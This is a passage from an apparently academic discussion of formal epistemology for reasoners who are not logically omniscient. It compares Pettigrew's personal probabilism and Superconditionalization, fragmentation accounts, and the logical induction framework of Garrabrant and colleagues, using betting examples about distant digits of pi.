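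Pettigrew's arguments for Superconditionalization don't fully cover cases like this. When he evaluates a plan for responding to E, he considers only worlds where E is true. Staffel and De Bona call this "pseudo-factivity", because he evaluates the plan as if what a person learns were true, though he doesn't assume that it is.

In their example, a person has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "X and E". Conditionalizing on E would give her a credence of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in X, but she plans to adopt 0.4. She pays $0.40 for a $1 bet on "X and E", and $0.08 for a bet that pays $0.40 if E is false. If she becomes certain of E, she then sells a $1 bet on X for $0.40. The table shows her overall result if she becomes certain of E.

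| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| E is true | loses $0.08 | loses $0.08 |
| E is false | loses $0.68 | gains $0.32 |

Pettigrew's argument covers only the top row, where the agent loses $0.08 whether X is true or false. If her certainty is mistaken and X is false, she makes a profit, so these bets don't guarantee a loss.

Staffel and De Bona argue that the bottom row matters although she has ruled it out, because a sensible person knows that she sometimes becomes certain of falsehoods, even if she can't tell when. She therefore has reason to want an argument for her way of updating that also covers those cases.

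The Weak General Reflection Principle, which Pettigrew had defended elsewhere for ordinary possible worlds, turns Huttegger's condition into a norm. It requires a person's present credences to be a weighted average of those she might have later. If they aren't, a bookmaker can make some trades with her now and reverse them later at a profit. Once he has reversed them, his profit doesn't depend on which sentences are true.

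The example shows how this works if we assume that she will become certain either that E is true or that it is false. Today she buys a $1 bet on "X and E" for $0.40 and sells a $0.40 bet on E for $0.32, so she is down $0.08. If she becomes certain of E, her credence in "X and E" will be 0.4, so each bet will be worth $0.40 to her. If she becomes certain that E is false, each will be worth nothing to her. In both cases she is willing to reverse both trades at no net cost. She then has no bets left and has lost $0.08, even if her certainty was mistaken.

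The principle alone doesn't imply Superconditionalization, because someone who planned to ignore everything she learned would satisfy it. Staffel and De Bona add the condition that her planned credences for E must be compatible with being certain of E. They prove that the principle and this condition together imply Superconditionalization, and they extend the betting and accuracy arguments for the principle to personally possible worlds. Given Bob's certainty, updating on his wrong answer is now the right response, even from the standpoint of someone who knows he may be mistaken.

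Staffel and De Bona leave readers to choose among three responses. The most permissive is to accept that Bob is rational. If a tree expert had mistakenly told him that his tree was a suitable species, we wouldn't call him irrational for believing it, and from his perspective his calculation is just as trustworthy.

A more moderate response keeps the update rule but adds separate norms for how people become certain of things. Bayesians need some norms of this kind anyway, since conditionalizing does not forbid certainty based on a lucky guess. Such norms could excuse a subtle error and condemn a careless one, but the theory's judgments about who is rational would then depend largely on them rather than on the update rule.

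The remaining response is to reject personally possible worlds and say that Bayesian models represent what a person's evidence supports, whether or not she has worked it out. On this view, Bob would be rational to trust the expert but is irrational to trust his own miscalculation, because he could have reached the correct answer by reasoning alone. Staffel and De Bona consider this the most promising way to resist their argument.

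The moderate response fits Pettigrew's account best, since he already suggests that only reliable processes rule worlds out. But to settle Bob's case, we must also decide how to describe his process. His arithmetic may be reliable in general, even though calculations that contain his particular error are not.

### Access and fragmentation

Pettigrew represents a person's ignorance of logic by the impossible worlds that she hasn't ruled out. Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that this describes what goes wrong. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain the threat step by step without telling him anything new, because he already knew where the pieces were and how they could move. If he gave some credence to an impossible world where his move was safe, it is hard to say what that world would be like. Perhaps his opponent's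 bishop couldn't reach the crucial square in that world, but he never thought the bishop couldn't reach it. Schwarz concludes that his problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

Pettigrew can use a list of sentences that marks as true both every fact about the chess position and "this move is safe", without having to describe a world where they all hold. The list is enough to work out which bets a person should accept, but it doesn't explain why she missed the checkmate.

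Schwarz finds it more promising to suppose that a person's information is divided into fragments. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give each person several credence functions, which guide her in different circumstances. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may be unable to think of a six-letter English word ending in "mt". She can use what she knows about the spelling when someone asks her about "dreamt", but not when she looks at the blanks in a crossword. Each credence function is coherent, and in each circumstance it must respect obvious logical relations among the sentences she is attending to. The mathematician can therefore use her results from March and May in different circumstances without ever combining them.

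Elga and Rayo treat thinking as a series of choices about what to attend to next. In their example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but he can't see this at a glance. He can accept the bet, refuse it, or think about part of the sentence, and he should choose whichever option has the highest expected utility. Attending to a part teaches him how its truth depends on the truth of its components, and this information becomes available to him in other circumstances. After enough steps, he sees that the sentence is false and declines the bet.

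This extends Pettigrew's comparison of costs and benefits to each step of a train of thought. It also raises a problem for both accounts, because deciding whether to think itself takes thought, which has a cost. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that at some point a person must choose without weighing the costs and benefits of how she chooses.

Even fragments may be too coherent to describe ordinary people. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses Bjerring and Tang's objection that, in a single circumstance, a person may recognize that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, yet fail to see that the first entails the third. Elga and Rayo give her one coherent credence function in that circumstance, so they must credit her with the information she misses. Zeynep Soysal makes a similar point about chess players, who don't lose track of the rules or the position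 while they search for a move.

The same article looks for the limit in how a mind processes its representations, and illustrates this with a machine that Robert Stalnaker imagined. One component registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Together they carry the information about whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it until someone adds a third component that combines their outputs.

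Schwarz also considers fragmentation "a crude simplification". People can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He would like a model that doesn't make all of a person's information instantly accessible and doesn't rely on detailed assumptions about how her mind stores it. He isn't sure such a model exists, because failures of access may have too many causes to fit a simple, systematic description.

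## A distant digit of pi: Pettigrew's account compared with logical induction

Savage's bettor has to risk money on a remote digit of pi that she hasn't calculated. Pettigrew's account allows her a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7, which standard Probabilism forbids, but it doesn't require that credence.

Suppose she knows that the digit is exactly one of 0 to 9 and hasn't ruled out any of them. If we consider only the ten sentences "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on, she has ten personally possible worlds, one for each digit. Personal Probabilism then allows any ten non-negative credences that add up to 1. She may have a credence of 0.1 in each sentence, or a credence of 0.9 that the digit is a 7 with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other digits, or she may be certain that it is a 7.

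In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley object to this kind of freedom. Methods like Hacking's relax the laws of probability until someone has proved the relevant implication, but they don't specify "how probabilities should be assigned before the implication is proven". One of the group's aims was to help AI scientists design systems that reason about computer programs and about themselves. They describe their approach as similar in spirit to Hacking's, since it also weakens the Dutch Book Argument. Their main change is to limit who can bet against the reasoner.

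### A market in sentences

Logical induction is a theory about a reasoner that revises its probabilities every day, forever. The reasoner receives proved sentences from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

The reasoner's probabilities are prices. Each day, every sentence has a price, a fraction from 0 to 1. If the price is 0.1, traders can buy or sell a share in the sentence for 10 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

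A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n determines how many shares of each of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. For an efficiently computable trader, the time needed to write down the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices. To see why, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price, so no price could balance the market. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

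In logical induction, as in Pettigrew's account, a world can simply be a list of sentences marked true or false. The plausible worlds on day n are those that make every sentence in Dₙ true and respect the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives. They need not respect arithmetic, so until the deductive process settles the digit of pi, that digit is 7 at some plausible worlds and something else at others.

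A trader's net worth at a world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value of its shares at that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth is bounded below but not above across all days and all worlds plausible on each day. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the price of Peirce's Law, the tautology T from the truth-table example, stayed at 0.70 forever. T is true at every plausible world, so a trader that bought one share a day would gain $0.30 a day at every such world. A logical inductor therefore can't keep this price forever, and it can't keep the price of an arithmetical theorem at 0.50 forever either. If the proof arrives on day 100, a trader that has bought one share of the theorem a day may be down $49.50 on day 99 at plausible worlds where the theorem is false. From day 100 on, the trader is ahead at every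 plausible world and gains another $0.50 a day.

Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prices of the ten sentences about the digit add up to $0.90, a trader can buy a share in each and be sure of collecting $1 once the deductive process establishes that exactly one of them is true.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm lists all the efficiently computable traders and takes one more into account each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It then merges the copies into one trader, giving the copy of the kth trader with a budget of $b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough to limit the merged trader's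 total losses, so if any trader exploits the market, the merged trader does too.

The algorithm then looks for prices at which the merged trader can't make money. Suppose the price of every sentence the trader would buy is raised and the price of every sentence it would sell is lowered, with all prices kept between $0 and $1. Because the trader's strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

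The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the merged trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gains never exceed $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader does.

### What the criterion implies about the digit

The result about pi concerns a whole sequence of digits. Garrabrant and colleagues pick out positions in pi with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that calculating the digits soon becomes hopeless. Their nth sentence is the claim that the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7. The sentences are easy to write down, and each one is provable or refutable.

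The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out sentences whose long-run frequency of truth differs from 0.1. More exactly, a method gives each sentence a weight from 0 to 1, with the weights summing to infinity, and the weighted proportion of true sentences must tend to 0.1 for every such method.

If the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. Suppose it instead fell to 0.06 or lower infinitely often. A trader could buy shares on those days, and in the long run a tenth of the shares would pay $1, for an average profit of at least 4 cents a share. By never holding more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, the trader could limit its losses while its gains grew without bound. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit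 moves towards 0 or 1.

The theorem doesn't show that the digits of pi really are this hard to predict. It also doesn't constrain the price on any particular day, because changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. One could take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor.

A reasoner can therefore be certain today that a particular distant digit is a 7 and still meet the criterion. In fact, whatever credences a person has on each day of her life, some logical inductor has those numbers, rounded to fractions, as its prices on the same days. So the complaint against Hacking also applies to the logical induction criterion if we ask what Savage's bettor should think about one digit today.

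### Patterns and priors

The complaint has more force against a lasting habit. Suppose someone calculates the digits of pi one after another, and before each calculation has a credence of 0.9 that the digit will be a 7. About a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, but she treats the digits as independent, so this never affects what she expects next.

She satisfies both of Pettigrew's norms. Her credences are always a weighted average of her personally possible worlds, and a single set of weights yields them before and after each calculation. No bookmaker can guarantee her a loss, because she hasn't ruled out the worlds where the remaining digits are mostly 7s. But no logical inductor could price these sentences at 0.90 indefinitely, because a trader could sell shares at that price, pay out on only a tenth of them, and make an average profit of 80 cents a share.

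With different weights, she would learn from the digits. She might start by treating every possible combination of long-run frequencies for the ten digits as equally likely. After she has calculated N digits, k of them 7s, her credence that the next is a 7 will be (k + 1)/(N + 10). This is 0.1 at the start, and also after 1,000 digits that include 100 sevens. Superconditionalization allows both these weights and the ones that keep her from learning, just as ordinary Bayesian theory allows someone to treat a coin's tosses as independent and never learn its bias.

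The complaint identifies a gap in Pettigrew's account, though most Bayesians share it. He could try to fill it by requiring a person to have equal credences in alternatives when she has no reason to favor any of them. Her credence would then be 0.1 in each of the ten digits, but if she considered only "7" and "not 7", it would be 0.5 in each.

Logical inductors also learn patterns that have no exceptions. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. We can find its output for a particular input by running it, but this takes longer as the inputs grow. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" nevertheless tends to 1 as n grows, however long the program takes to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough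 of them. The price of the general statement, that the program never outputs anything else, stays below 1 even in the limit, because the theory can't prove it.

### Point by point

| | Pettigrew's account | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Credences at one time, and a plan for updating them | An infinite sequence of prices |
| Worlds that count | Those the person hasn't ruled out | Those that fit the theorems so far and respect the connectives |
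| What it forbids | Any sure loss at those worlds | Unlimited gains, at limited risk, by an efficiently computable trader |
| Support from accuracy | Yes | None offered |
| Certainty without proof | Allowed | Allowed for a time, but not in the limit |
| When to think harder | When the expected gain exceeds the cost | No advice |

The two theories differ about the mathematician who proved that A implies B and that B implies C but never combined the results. Personal Probabilism already forbids her to be more confident of A than of C. A logical inductor whose deductive process contains both implications may still price A above C for a while, but it can't do so by a fixed margin forever, because a trader could sell A and buy C every day. Logical induction fits the way people actually make connections, but it doesn't require them to make a connection by any particular time.

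Pettigrew also supports his norms with the accuracy argument, while logical induction relies on betting alone. None of the twelve groups of properties that Garrabrant and colleagues derive from their criterion concerns a measure of inaccuracy such as squared error. The closest are results about calibration. For example, if a logical inductor prices sentences near 0.8 infinitely often, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to a value near 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can improve its calibration by cheating, for instance by assigning 80% to sentences it is sure are true to offset errors elsewhere. They therefore also prove that, when such proportions converge, no efficient method can find a lasting bias in the prices.

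The two theories also treat learning differently. Under Superconditionalization, a person removes worlds and rescales the weights of the rest. The logical induction algorithm instead works out each day's prices afresh, so that the traders can't profit from them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this way of updating "not very transparent" and don't claim to have solved Garber's problem of old evidence.

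Two theorems in the 2016 paper nevertheless bring logical induction closer to conditionalizing. The first is that conditional prices, found by dividing the price of "X and E" by the price of E, form a logical inductor for the theory with E added as an axiom. The definition caps these prices at 1, because the market's prices may not yet reflect the meaning of "and". On day 17, for example, the price of "X and E" might be 0.12 and the price of E only 0.01. Pettigrew allows similar credences in someone who hasn't yet grasped what "X and E" means.

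Garrabrant and colleagues' other theorem, "No Expected Net Update", is that a logical inductor's prices come to match its expectations of its later prices. If a claim about a digit is priced at 0.1 today, and the inductor expects the deductive process to settle the digit by some later day, it gives probability 0.1 to a price near 1 on that day and probability 0.9 to a price near 0, which averages to today's 0.1. The theorem is a long-run, approximate counterpart of the reflection principle that Staffel and De Bona used to support Superconditionalization.

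Pettigrew's norms allow the dogmatic student to remain certain forever that T is not a tautology. A logical inductor eventually corrects such mistakes. In the limit, it prices theorems at 1, refutable sentences at 0, and sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute strictly in between. If the price of a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute tended to 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but the total value of its shares would grow without limit in worlds where the sentence is true.

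A logical inductor is therefore certain of every theorem in the limit, but no program can calculate how long this will take. If a program could calculate a day after which the price of any given theorem stays above, say, 0.99, we could use it to decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that for a theory that includes arithmetic.

Pettigrew offers more than logical induction does on the question of when to think. Suppose Savage's bettor will win $10 if she correctly guesses whether the digit is a 7. With a credence of 0.1, she should guess that it isn't, for an expected $9. Calculating the digit first would guarantee her the $10, so she should do it if it costs less than $1. If her credence were 0.5, calculating would be worth up to $5, and if she were certain that the digit is a 7, it would be worth nothing.

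Pettigrew's advice thus depends on a credence that his norms leave open. Logical induction provides a method for setting that credence, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about". Someone could in principle take her credences from a logical inductor and use Pettigrew's test to decide whether to calculate. However, the algorithm is far too slow for this, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use.

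### Whether one reasoner can satisfy both

The two theories can disagree about the same reasoner. Pettigrew's norms permit a reasoner to keep a credence of 0.9 that each distant digit of pi is a 7, but the logical induction criterion rules this out. Conversely, the logical induction algorithm meets that criterion but can break one of Pettigrew's norms. Each day it gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, so many tautologies and their negations are both priced at 0. If we treat those prices as credences and the plausible worlds as the reasoner's personally possible ones, the algorithm violates Personal Probabilism every day.

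But the two requirements are compatible. Suppose that each day the reasoner has credences only in the finitely many sentences the merged trader might trade, and that its personally possible worlds are the plausible ones. We can then change the price adjustment. We add to each price the number of shares the merged trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell, and then move to the nearest set of prices that is a weighted average of the plausible worlds, instead of stopping each price at 0 or 1. Brouwer's theorem again guarantees prices that the adjustment leaves unchanged, and at those prices the merged trader can't profit at any plausible world. Every world plausible later is also plausible now, so the rest of the proof works as before. The resulting reasoner obeys Personal Probabilism every day, and no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

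Even with this change, the reasoner may violate Superconditionalization. Its credences on each day come from some set of weights on the plausible worlds, but the construction does not require tomorrow's weights to be today's with some worlds removed and the rest rescaled.
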